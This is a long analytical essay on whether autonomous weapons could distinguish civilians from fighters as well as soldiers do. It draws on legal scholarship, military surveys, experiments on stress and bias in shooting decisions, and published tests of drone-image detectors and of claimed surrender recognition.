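A man in ordinary clothes walking along the edge of a field with a rifle on his shoulder could be a fighter or a civilian. Sharkey argued in an earlier article, which Heller quotes, that in a war against fighters without uniforms, knowing whom to kill requires a human understanding of other people's intentions and likely behaviour. Wood would have both soldiers and machines wait for a hostile act. The remaining questions would then be whether the man is armed and whether he is directing his weapon at friendly forces or at people protected from attack, and Wood thinks software can handle those.

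This works for most of the day. The farmer gives no grounds for attack by carrying a rifle on his shoulder, but he does by firing it at a patrol. The cases in between are harder. If he takes aim, his target may be the patrol on the road or a stray dog among his sheep, and the two may lie in the same direction from the drone. Or he might fire at men who are driving off his cattle. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation, which Heller cites, requires an act designed to support one of the parties to the conflict. Shooting at cattle thieves does not meet that requirement, but from the air it could easily look like a small ambush.

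Outward signs are therefore enough in the farmer's case only if the weapon holds its fire until he is plainly attacking someone it can identify. Waiting raises the rate of false negatives, because an insurgent walking to an ambush with the same rifle will also pass unharmed until he opens fire. Soldiers who obey the law also miss some combatants this way.

Soldiers who have patrolled the valley for months may do better. They may know that men carry rifles to the fields at dawn, and may notice that this one is a stranger or that the village children have gone indoors. Wood's claim that people are no better off than machines is convincing for soldiers who have just arrived, but less so for those who know the place. Months of recordings of the valley might give a machine some of the same information, but it would then be relying on context, as the critics say it must.

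### A lookout with a telephone

The reply that outward signs are enough is least convincing in the case of a lookout. A man on a roof watches a patrol go by and talks on the phone. He may be giving the patrol's position to a mortar crew, or telling his daughter to stay indoors because there are soldiers in the street. His posture, the phone and even some of his words could be the same in both cases.

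Heller argues that direct participation does not generally depend on a person's state of mind. The ICRC's guidance refers to the objective purpose of the act, and Heller lists identifying targets for others among the acts that make a civilian a lawful target whatever the motive. This seems to be the right reading of the guidance, since a lookout who is bored or working for money is still taking part in hostilities. But the purpose of a lookout's phone call depends on who is at the other end and what they do with the information, which a camera pointed at him cannot record. The attacker still has to know that he is a lookout, even if his state of mind is irrelevant.

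Analysts might find evidence about that by intercepting the call, or by noticing that mortar rounds land shortly after each call. A machine could collect such evidence for weeks, probably more persistently than a soldier, but it would still have to interpret what it collected. Suppose the man lives opposite the main road and phones his family whenever a patrol passes, and insurgents also open fire whenever a patrol passes. His calls will regularly come just before the mortar rounds, though he has nothing to do with the attacks. Somebody has to think of that explanation and test it, for instance by checking whether the rounds also land on days when he is away.

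Wood says that a conservative targeting program would treat people like him as civilians until it had conclusive evidence otherwise. That would satisfy the rule of doubt and protect the man warning his daughter. It would also protect the man directing the mortars, because the weapon would be sparing civilians without distinguishing them from fighters.

Outward signs at a single moment are not enough to identify the lookout, and the critics are right that his conduct can be understood only in context. They have less reason to assume that soldiers usually know the context. A nervous patrol that sees a man with a telephone on a roof may have little more information about him than a drone does, and it has to decide faster.

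### Impossible, or not yet possible

Critics differ over how permanent these limits are. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why robots could not recognise surrender, because if people can do it, a sophisticated enough machine could too, though in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Sharkey suspects that discrimination at a human level may be "computationally intractable", meaning no practical amount of computing would achieve it, but he admits in a footnote that an unforeseen development could change his mind. He thought even limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, might take up to fifty years.

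Human Rights Watch argued in 2012, as a matter of principle, that even weapons with human-like cognition would lack emotion, compassion and the ability to understand people. If that were true by definition, no test result could count in a machine's favour. The ICRC instead holds that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful. Better recognition software would not refute that position, though it might give those people better information.

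The multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 count heavily against the claim that machines cannot, in principle, understand context and intention. These models accept images and often sound as well as text, and they learn from huge numbers of examples. Given a photograph of a mother running after two children with plastic guns, such a model can describe the scene as a game and suggest why she looks afraid. It can do this without a coded definition of play, and whether or not it has ever felt fear. In 2023 Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, wrote that programming a machine to show common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he thought was decades away. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for the common sense needed to interpret everyday scenes.

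A weapon with common sense about everyday scenes may still be unreliable in battle. Photographs of family life are common, but footage of a wounded man trying to surrender to a drone, seen through smoke by a thermal camera, is scarce. The most capable models also run on large computers in data centres. A weapon that used one would need a communications link, and Sparrow counts the ability to operate without such links among the main advantages of autonomous weapons. A model small enough to run on the weapon itself will usually be less capable.

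An enemy will also try to make the model fail. The ICRC lists deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Briggs's point about trickery still applies to a machine with common sense, which may have good general knowledge of false surrenders and still fail to spot one, as people do.

Multimodal models change less in the case of the lookout. A model can list innocent reasons for a man to be on a roof with a telephone, which simple matching to a target profile cannot do. This would help a weapon apply the rule of doubt. But general knowledge of why people make telephone calls is not enough to determine why this man is making one. And if the model can find an innocent explanation for nearly everyone in the town, the people who deploy the weapon must still decide how unlikely that explanation has to be before the weapon may fire.

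## Surveys and experiments on how soldiers identify people

Whether machines would make fewer mistakes than soldiers depends partly on how many mistakes soldiers make, which is hard to measure. A patrol often never learns whether the man it shot was a fighter, and almost never learns whether a man it let pass was one. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: surveys of how troops treat civilians, estimates of why civilians die, and experiments in which people must decide quickly whether to shoot.

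### The 2006 survey in Iraq

Arkin's claim about angry troops comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), the fourth in a series of surveys of American forces in Iraq. It mainly assessed the troops' mental health and the care available to them. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the general commanding the multinational force asked for the survey, which ran from 28 August to 3 October 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and was the first in the series to include questions about battlefield ethics.

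Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines surveyed agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save the life of a fellow service member. Major General Pollock, who presented the findings, pointed out that these troops had been seeing their friends injured. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, Pollock said that they had such thoughts but did not act on them. However, about 10 per cent of troops admitted mistreating civilians, either through violence or by damaging property, according to the Reuters report *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian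 abuse* (2007).

*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists the soldiers' answers to individual questions in 2006 and in a larger survey in 2007.

| Soldiers' answers | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
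| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Members of my unit "modify" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Members of my unit "ignore" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% |

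The last row conflicts with the press reports, which said that 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines in 2006 would report such a comrade. Neither account explains the gap, but one of them may have left out soldiers who skipped the question.

These answers are also easy to misread. Soldiers responded on a five-point scale, and Warner and colleagues counted those who agreed or strongly agreed, so the rest included the undecided. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) counts the undecided as refusing when it states that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines "would not report" a comrade. Similarly, the finding on dignity and respect does not mean that most soldiers thought civilians deserved neither.

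The survey did not represent the whole force. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat (Jelinek, 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*). That matters little here, because soldiers in these units have to decide most often whether to shoot. A more serious weakness is that the soldiers reported their own conduct, and some may have kept quiet about what they had done even though the survey was anonymous.

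Soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. Arkin relies on this result, but the same soldiers may have had all three characteristics, since heavy combat makes people angry and ill. When Warner and colleagues analysed several factors together in a later sample, the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted misconduct, and post-traumatic stress disorder made no significant difference after they allowed for combat. Anger may therefore explain less of the mistreatment than the simple comparison suggests.

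### What attitudes can show about mistaken identity

The survey mostly measured soldiers' willingness to obey the rules and to hold comrades to them. It covered misconduct such as kicking a man the soldier knows to be a civilian, which breaks the law even though the soldier has identified him correctly. It did not cover mistaken identity, so it can't show how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters.

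Attitudes could still influence mistakes by changing how much evidence a soldier waits for. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *K* the weight the soldier gives to killing a civilian, and *L* the weight given to letting a fighter go. Shooting carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*K*, and holding fire carries an expected loss of *pL*. A soldier who compares the two will shoot when

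*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If killing a civilian seems nine times as bad to a soldier as letting a fighter go, he waits to shoot until he is 90 per cent certain that the person is a fighter. If the two seem equally bad, he shoots once he is more than 50 per cent certain. Contempt for civilians lowers *K*, how bad killing a civilian seems, and fear of being killed raises *L*, how bad letting a fighter go seems. Either will make even a soldier with perfect eyesight shoot on weaker evidence.

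This is a simplification, since soldiers do not make explicit calculations in combat and the law does not let them choose the weights. But it explains why the answers about dignity and respect are relevant to distinction. The answers about rules of engagement matter for the same reason. Those rules often state what a soldier must see before firing, and a unit that "modifies" them may be lowering the standard. The survey did not count mistaken shots, so it does not measure the size of the effect.

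Soldiers' conduct can also change. After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general commanding one division in Iraq ordered a training programme, which Warner and colleagues helped to develop and then evaluated. Leaders at each level taught the leaders directly below them in small-group sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. They showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, including one in which soldiers must decide whether a child is an enemy combatant, and discussed how the scenes related to the unit's own situation.

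The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 from the same brigade surveyed about three months after it. The share admitting unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. However, the study had no untrained brigade for comparison, and the fighting may have eased between the two surveys. Soldiers whose own commanders had recently told them how to behave may also have been less willing to admit lapses. Even if the real improvement was only half as large, a robot that behaves better than the soldiers of 2006 might not behave better than those soldiers would after an hour and a half of instruction.

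### How many civilians die through mistaken identity

Heller cites Gregory McNeal, who attributed 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification, and Larry Lewis, who attributed 50 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it. McNeal's figure presumably covers only deaths caused by American or allied forces, because insurgents killed many civilians on purpose in both countries.

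Both estimates suggest that mistaken identity is one of the main reasons armies that try to obey the law kill civilians. Better identification, by a machine or a person, could therefore save many lives. It would not have helped the civilians in the remaining 30 to 50 per cent, some of whom will have died near a correctly identified target.

But these are shares of deaths, and comparing soldiers with machines requires an error rate. Suppose soldiers decide whether to shoot a thousand times, and in doing so kill two civilians, one of them by mistaken identity. The share is 50 per cent. If they make a million decisions with the same result, the share is still 50 per cent, though the error rate is a thousand times lower. To calculate that rate, someone would have to count the encounters in which soldiers correctly held their fire, and most of those leave no record. The estimates also do not separate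 the causes of misidentification, such as fear, exhaustion, a bad tip-off or an enemy in civilian clothes, which can all lead to the same entry in a casualty report.

### Fear and anger

Experiments can separate these causes to some extent. Heller reviews dozens of them to support his complaint that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. He returns to Human Rights Watch's example of the children with toy guns, but makes the children fifteen years old and the soldier a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. He argues that such a soldier is very likely to mistake the mother's fear for anger or the game for an attack, or to pull the trigger by reflex.

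In a 2012 experiment, Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious and asked them to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. Heller reports that the anxious officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions as officers under little anxiety. They shot nearly one in five of the surrendering suspects.

The same figures imply that the calmer officers got about one case in ten wrong, so anxiety accounted for roughly half of the errors. The other half had another cause, perhaps the shortage of time or the similarity between raising a hand to surrender and raising one to fire. A machine would not make the errors due to anxiety, but it would still have to tell the two movements apart.

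Fear seems to affect decisions to shoot largely by changing how much evidence people demand. Katherine Gamble and colleagues (2018) had active-duty infantry decide whether to shoot at targets on a realistic course. Under high stress, the soldiers shot at more targets, both friend and foe, which the researchers attributed to a desire for self-preservation. This matches the formula's prediction that a higher *L* leads to more false positives but leaves fewer enemies unharmed. The experiment is good evidence for Arkin's premise that a machine with no life to protect could wait before shooting.

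Anxiety also worsens a soldier's aim. In an experiment by Nicky Nibbeling and colleagues (2014), it reduced the accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. A soldier may identify the right man but hit the person beside him, so a machine with steadier aim could save civilians even if it identified people no better than a soldier does.

Heller's evidence on anger is less direct. He cites research in which angry soldiers were more likely to ignore new information and stick to what they already preferred. Anger about one event also makes people blame others who had nothing to do with it, so a soldier who has just lost a friend may judge a stranger more harshly. He also cites a study in which angry American soldiers were more likely to kick, hit and verbally abuse noncombatants. Like the 2006 survey, that study concerns the mistreatment of people whom the soldiers had recognised as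 noncombatants. It does not measure how often angry soldiers misidentify people, for example by mistaking a telephone for a pistol.

### Fatigue

In a 2001 study by Rolf Larsen, 59 per cent of extremely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller presents this as an effect of exhaustion, but he gives no figure for rested cadets, some of whom might also have obeyed.

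On his description, the result is also about obedience more than perception. The cadets only had to be willing to fire without knowing whether the people were combatants. Lack of sleep would not affect a machine, but one built simply to follow orders would have fired every time. It would need something like the certainty threshold in Arkin's ethical governor to hold fire.

Mental tiredness can impair judgement within an hour. Heller cites a study in which 49 minutes of a demanding mental task made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to wrongly shoot at a target. James Head and colleagues (2017) then used a task in which soldiers repeatedly had to stop themselves from responding, as they must when they hold their fire. These soldiers became 33 per cent more likely to wrongly shoot at a target, although 96 per cent of them had one of the two highest marksmanship ratings.

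Heller describes this as the error rate more than doubling, but he seems to be comparing the two studies with each other rather than tired soldiers with rested ones. He also doesn't make clear whether the percentages are relative increases or percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although its direction is clear enough. If rested soldiers wrongly shoot at 10 targets in 100, an increase of 33 per cent means about 13, while an increase of 33 percentage points means 43.

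H. R. Lieberman and colleagues (2002) studied Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in simulated combat. The men's vigilance, reactions, reasoning and short-term memory all deteriorated substantially, more than they would have from alcohol intoxication or sedative drugs. The exercise combined lack of sleep with extreme weather, physical exertion and verbal abuse from superiors, so the study cannot show how much of the decline came from tiredness and how much from emotion. Soldiers in combat often experience all of these at once.

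Steady attention is probably a more dependable advantage for machines than freedom from anger. A sentry's concentration declines over a long night, whereas software applies the same procedure in the thirtieth hour as in the first. But consistency does not make the procedure accurate, and a program that cannot tell a shepherd's stick from a rifle will keep making that mistake.

### Expectation

Arkin's worry that people see what they expect to see applies even when they are rested and calm. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole (2012) asked students to identify as quickly as possible whether men in pictures were holding a gun or a neutral object. The students held a gun in some tests and a ball in others. When they held a gun, they were more likely to report guns in the pictures and to raise their own weapon in response. Because soldiers carry guns, Heller expects them to see weapons that are not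 there. A machine would not get this bias from carrying a weapon, but its designers could create a similar one by training it mainly on pictures of armed men.

Stereotypes have a comparable effect. In experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002), participants briefly saw images of Black and white men holding either guns or objects such as phones and wallets, and had to decide whether to shoot. They wrongly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Race did not affect how well they told armed men from unarmed ones, but they needed less certainty that a man had a gun before they shot a Black man.

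Kevin Fleming and colleagues (2010) found a related pattern in American military cadets, who mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. This is worrying for an army fighting in Iraq or Afghanistan, where most of the men its soldiers meet may look like those in the pictures. Software could learn the same association, but its designers could test for it by showing it the same tool held by different people.

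Other research weakens the assumption that soldiers would recognise the frightened mother's expression. Nicola Binetti and colleagues (2022) found that people differ considerably in what they think fear, sadness and anger look like. According to Heller, participants often mistook fear for sadness and sadness for anger. Feeling an emotion does not guarantee that someone can recognise it in a stranger, although Human Rights Watch is right that a soldier can feel fear and a machine cannot.

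First impressions cause errors too. Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick (1995) tested operators of the Patriot, an American air defence missile. Aircraft appeared one at a time on their screens and made a series of moves, some typical of friendly aircraft and some of hostile ones. The operators judged the same moves differently depending on their order. Misleading information caused more mistakes when it came early, because the operators had made up their minds before the accurate information arrived.

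In principle, a program can avoid this error completely. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, so the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 1. One observation is four times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one, and another is eight times as likely from a friendly aircraft as from a hostile one. If the observations are independent, the program multiplies the odds by 4 and by 1/8. In either order, the result is odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of one in three that the aircraft is hostile. But if the observation suggesting a hostile aircraft comes first, a weapon that fires as soon as the odds reach 4 to 1 will fire before the second observation. The software has to wait for both observations to avoid the error, and an air defence system may have only seconds to decide.

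Sharkey responded to research of this kind by proposing to spend the money on training soldiers better. Heller replies that reviews by the US Army and Canada's defence department found little that works. For example, officers can learn to consider the opposite of whatever they are about to decide, but soldiers under fire do not have time to do this. The film-based lessons in Iraq changed how soldiers said they treated civilians, but this does not refute Heller, because a soldier can be considerate towards civilians and still misperceive what one of them is holding.

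### Poor information

Some mistakes happen because the information was wrong or incomplete, or because nobody asked how much it proved. Heller repeats a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A commander learns that three enemy officials are driving towards the border in a white Jeep with a black roof. A drone destroys a Jeep that fits the description, killing the civilians inside. The commander had not asked how common such Jeeps were in the area, where most cars were white Jeeps with black roofs.

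Real attacks have followed the same pattern. Before American forces struck a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, they took the building's arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in that region. This tendency, known as confirmation bias, also contributed to the 2021 Kabul strike, according to the general who investigated it.

A machine unaffected by emotion would also have struck the Jeep if given the same description. But software is well suited to checking base rates. It could have counted the white Jeeps in a week of drone footage of the roads and shown the commander that his description matched several hundred cars. It wouldn't need to be able to fire to do this, so the example is as much an argument for decision-support systems as for autonomous weapons.

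Heller accepts that the people who program and activate autonomous weapons also have biases. He expects these biases to do less damage because they decide before the fighting starts, with time to consult others and reconsider. This is plausible for errors caused by haste. Time helps much less when everyone consulted believes the same wrong report, and a programmer working months in advance has no report about the particular people the weapon will meet.

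### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Laboratory experiments could make soldiers look either better or worse at identifying people than they are in combat. Experimenters cannot ethically make participants believe that they are about to die, and if mild anxiety doubles the number of wrongful shots, real terror may increase it further. But Witt and Brockmole tested students, who have had no training in when to hold their fire. Most of these tasks also demanded an answer as quickly as possible, whereas a soldier can sometimes take cover, shout a warning or ask a comrade what he sees. Heller notes, however, that close-knit groups under pressure tend to agree with one another instead of correcting mistakes.

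Experimenters also decide how many of the people in their pictures are armed. If half have guns, participants learn to expect a gun about half the time, whereas a patrol in a quiet town may pass hundreds of unarmed people for every armed one. A laboratory error rate is therefore not an estimate of how often soldiers shoot civilians in the field. The experiments are more useful for showing which conditions make people's judgement worse.

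One study suggests that professionals share the weaknesses found in more artificial settings. Bruce Perrin and colleagues (1993) gave naval officers trained in air defence six realistic 18-minute scenarios in which they judged how threatening incoming aircraft were. The officers had radar data, flight schedules, intercepted conversations and replies to radio warnings. They still neglected base rates and the reliability of their sources, and remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. However, the officers were watching screens, which is a different task from the one infantry face.

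Different teams, using different participants and methods, have obtained broadly similar results on stereotypes and on stress. Both police officers and infantry shot more under stress, so that result is unlikely to be peculiar to one laboratory. Heller cites only the original work on Larsen's cadets and on the students holding guns, so those findings deserve less weight until others replicate them.

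None of these experiments tested soldiers and a machine on the same scenes. They show that soldiers' judgement deteriorates under conditions that are normal in war. A machine unaffected by those conditions could still perform worse than an exhausted soldier if it was poor at recognising people.

### Compassion and reluctance to kill

All this research treats emotion as a source of error, but Human Rights Watch argues that compassion is "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". In that passage, which Heller quotes, it accepts that fear and anger would not sway autonomous weapons, but says the weapons would also lack compassion. It has also written of people's "innate resistance to killing". A soldier who feels this resistance might refuse an unlawful order, or spare someone he could lawfully have killed.

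The evidence for such restraint is mostly anecdotal. The philosopher Michael Walzer describes British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, who saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, exposed to their fire. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away instead. Larsen's experiment also provides some support, although Heller uses it to show that exhausted people behave badly. Fifty-nine per cent of the cadets were willing to fire, so about 41 per cent were not, despite an order and extreme lack of sleep.

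Heller, however, writes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. His footnote supports only the weaker claim that 90 per cent of soldiers in the Vietnam War shot at the enemy, and some who fire in the enemy's direction may not be trying to hit anyone. Even so, the figure suggests that any innate resistance to killing is too weak to keep most trained soldiers from firing. The figure concerns enemy soldiers, and people may well be more reluctant to shoot civilians.

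Heller also argues that compassion has no role in applying the law, which never requires anyone to spare a lawful target. Heller is right about what the law requires, but soldiers may need some motive for obeying it. The 2006 survey suggests that a sense of legal duty is not always enough. In Warner and colleagues' figures, fewer than half of the soldiers said they would report a comrade even for killing an innocent person.

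A better objection to Human Rights Watch's argument is that compassion does little to restrain people who attack from a distance, such as a bomber crew at 25,000 feet or soldiers firing rockets at something 50 miles away. Heller says drone operators see the people below as little more than moving smudges. The argument therefore applies mainly to infantry and others who can see faces, and little compassion would be lost if an autonomous weapon replaced a long-range rocket.

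Heller then compares the lives that compassion saves with the lives that soldiers take deliberately. The Early Warning Project, which monitors mass killing, listed 20 places where armed groups were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Heller concludes that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. The massacres show that compassion often fails, but the comparison is biased because refusals, unlike massacres, usually leave no record. The numbers also cannot show what would have happened if none of the killers had been able to refuse.

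His alternative is a weapon like Arkin's ethical governor, but with legal rules that no commander can override. Such a weapon would be more reliable than a soldier's conscience if a government chose to build it. Like the governor, it would not protect a civilian it had wrongly identified as a fighter, whereas a soldier who made the same mistake might still hesitate.

Mercy towards enemy soldiers can also put others at risk. The sergeant at Anzio told the men that they should have killed the German, because he would now reveal the position of their trenches. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to kill others. The men made no error of distinction, because they knew he was an enemy soldier. Their mercy did not directly help civilians, so the example does not support the claim that compassion protects them.

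Heller also replies that compassion cannot prevent accidental or mistaken killing, which he considers by far the most common way civilians die in combat. But compassion could prevent some mistakes in the same way that fear causes them, by changing how certain a soldier needs to be before shooting. Someone who dreads killing an innocent person gives *K* a high value, and so waits for better evidence. A soldier who looks a second time because he does not want to shoot a child may notice that the gun is plastic.

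If that is how it works, a designer could give a machine much of the benefit without any feelings by setting a high threshold. The soldier would keep an advantage only where compassion does something a fixed threshold cannot, such as making him notice a detail nobody had thought to include. None of the experiments that Heller cites tested whether compassionate people shoot fewer civilians by mistake. Researchers could test this with the method that Nieuwenhuys and colleagues used for anxiety, by leading some officers to feel sympathy for the suspects beforehand and then counting how many surrendering suspects the officers shoot.

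## Tests of how well machines recognise people, weapons and surrender

A machine's mistakes are easier to count than a soldier's because engineers can test the machine on images whose contents they already know. Several teams have published such tests for finding people and vehicles. Results are much harder to find for recognising people who are surrendering or disabled by wounds, although the law protects both groups.

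### From an image to a decision to fire

Suppose a drone films a man crossing a farmyard with something long in his hands. The software receives the image as a grid of numbers. It must first detect him by marking the part of the grid that contains a person. It then classifies him with a label such as "fighter" or "civilian" and gives the label a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold that people have set, the weapon acts. Detection and classification can fail in different ways, even though many detectors do both in a single pass.

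Detection fails mostly when a person is small in the image, partly hidden or similar to the background. Many fast detectors work on images shrunk to 640 by 640 pixels. If such an image covers a farmyard 64 metres wide, each pixel covers 10 centimetres, so a man's shoulders span about five pixels and a rifle barrel is narrower than one. Zooming in would show the barrel but cut off most of the farmyard. Failing to detect a civilian is dangerous because the weapon then leaves that person out of its estimate of the harm an attack would do.

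Classification fails when nothing on the list of labels fits. Many classifiers compute a raw number for each label and convert these numbers into scores that add up to 100 per cent. If the raw numbers are *a* for "fighter" and *b* for "civilian", then

score for "fighter" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the man's score for "fighter" is 95 per cent. A scarecrow would also get a score for each label, because the formula always divides 100 per cent between the labels on the list. A classifier can therefore give a very high score to something unlike anything in its training data. Designers can add an "unknown" label or a separate check for unfamiliar images, but they then have to test how well it works.

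Engineers usually choose a score threshold from how scores relate to errors on test images, and that relation may not hold in a real village. Video also gives a weapon many chances to misidentify someone. Suppose a civilian has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the threshold in any one image, independently of the others. Over a hundred images, which a fast detector can process in about a second, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. A weapon should therefore not fire the first time a score is high enough. Its designers can require the label to stay the same for several seconds, but a man may still drop the object he is holding between the last image and the shot.

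### Finding people and soldiers

In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise things from a moving machine, in natural light and in varied places. It can now do so in many ordinary scenes, but it has done less well in recent military tests.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 video frames from a European defence project. The frames contain 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. Only the project's partners have the footage, so the detectors cannot have been trained on it. The detectors had to find people and vehicles but did not have to judge who was a soldier.

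The best detector reached an average precision of nearly 30 per cent, both from the air and from the ground. Average precision combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, across strict and lax thresholds for reporting a detection. A detection counts only if the box drawn around the person overlaps the correct box closely enough, so a score of 30 per cent does not mean that the detector missed 70 per cent of the people. The score is still low for such a basic task. Every detector struggled with small objects filmed from the air, and the researchers concluded that training on military images remains crucial. An army with plenty of its own footage could probably build a better detector, but might not publish the results.

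In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 1,700 military photographs taken by drones, with seven classes of object including soldiers, tanks and radars. They altered the photographs to imitate four viewing conditions and trained a separate copy of the detector for each.

| Version of the images | Detections that were wrong | Objects missed |
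|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 27% | 33% |
| Simulated thermal camera | 25% | 38% |
| Simulated night vision | 29% | 34% |
| Light fog and blur | 38% | 45% |

These figures cover all seven classes together, so the rates for soldiers alone could be higher or lower. On another measure, average precision, results were second best for the foggy images and worst for the greyscale ones, nearly the reverse of the table. The test is therefore weak evidence of which condition is hardest.

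The test conditions were also easier than they sound. The "thermal" images are ordinary photographs that the researchers recoloured by brightness, so a snowdrift looks hot. The researchers also trained each copy of the detector on the same kind of image they tested it on. None of the seven classes is "civilian", so the results do not show how often the detector would label a civilian as a soldier.

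Both teams considered speed when choosing their detectors. The most capable multimodal models of late 2026 would probably label a clear image more accurately than these detectors, but no model can reliably make out a rifle barrel narrower than a pixel.

### Uniforms, weapons, emblems and wounds

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood writes that machines can already recognise an enemy uniform, citing a policy report from 2016 and a law article from 2020. Parkin (2015), in *Killer Robots: The Soldiers That Never Sleep*, quotes a more cautious engineer at DoDAAM, a South Korean maker of automated gun turrets, who hoped that software would identify enemies by their uniforms "within a decade". That decade has passed, and there still seems to be no published error rate for recognising uniforms in the field. The task is hard because armies design uniforms to blend into the background,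 mud and body armour cover them, and civilians wear old army jackets.

There also seem to be no comparable figures for recognising a weapon in someone's hand in drone footage. The detector that Shuvo and colleagues trained may have learned to recognise soldiers by their rifles, their helmets or the trenches around them, and its overall accuracy does not show which. It may mark an armed farmer as a soldier if it relies on rifles, or a press photographer if it relies on helmets.

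Recognising protective emblems should be the easiest of these tasks, since a red cross on a white background is a simple, standard shape. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector marking the crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, but only as an illustration, with no error rate. Smoke or dirt could hide the cross, and a thermal camera may not register it if the red and white paint are equally warm.

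Most protected people carry no emblem. As *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out, a weapon would have to infer from ordinary or infrared video whether someone is surrendering, wounded or unarmed. A sleeping soldier is a lawful target and an unconscious one is protected, but the two may look the same on a thermal image. The 2021 paper describes recognition problems like these as ranging from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". That forecast seems reasonable, but it is not a measurement.

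Raised hands are probably easier to recognise than wounds. Software can estimate where a person's joints are in an image, so a simple rule could treat two wrists above the head as a surrender. The rule would also spare a man reaching up to pick fruit, which would do the attacker little harm. But it would miss less standard signals, such as the one-handed surrender of a soldier with a broken arm.

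### Whether weapons in use already recognise surrender

Wood goes further, writing that machines can *reliably* recognise laid-down arms and raised hands, and that some autonomous platforms already do. In the footnote, Wood writes only that certain South Korean systems "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender, and cites two articles.

Parkin describes DoDAAM's Super aEgis II gun turret but does not mention recognising surrender. The turret orders people to turn back, but when Parkin wrote, it could not tell friend from foe. DoDAAM originally gave it an automatic firing system, then added a requirement for human approval because customers feared that the gun would make a mistake.

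The claim comes from Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, and concerns a different gun, Samsung's SGR-A1, which guards the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Velez-Green writes that it can recognise "surrender motions", such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands, but describes no test and gives no error rate. Velez-Green also acknowledges that the robotic sensors of the time could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the gun to treat any human in the zone as an enemy.

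Other accounts of the gun describe more limited abilities. The brochure from its manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, *SGR series*, advertises a system that detects and tracks people and vehicles, with a weapon that an operator fires remotely, and does not mention surrender. The abstract of Kumagai's *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (2007) describes software that tells humans from animals and other objects. According to The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007), the software picks out intruders and alerts people, who decide how to respond. Franklin (2006), in *Samsung Goes to War*, reported that the robot warns intruders to surrender before it shoots, but it could issue that warning through a loudspeaker without being able to recognise surrender.

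The only hint of a test is a photograph from 2007, published by Human Rights Watch and captioned as showing a robot "during a test with a surrendering enemy soldier". The result is not in the caption. According to the caption, the robot fires if a human grants the command.

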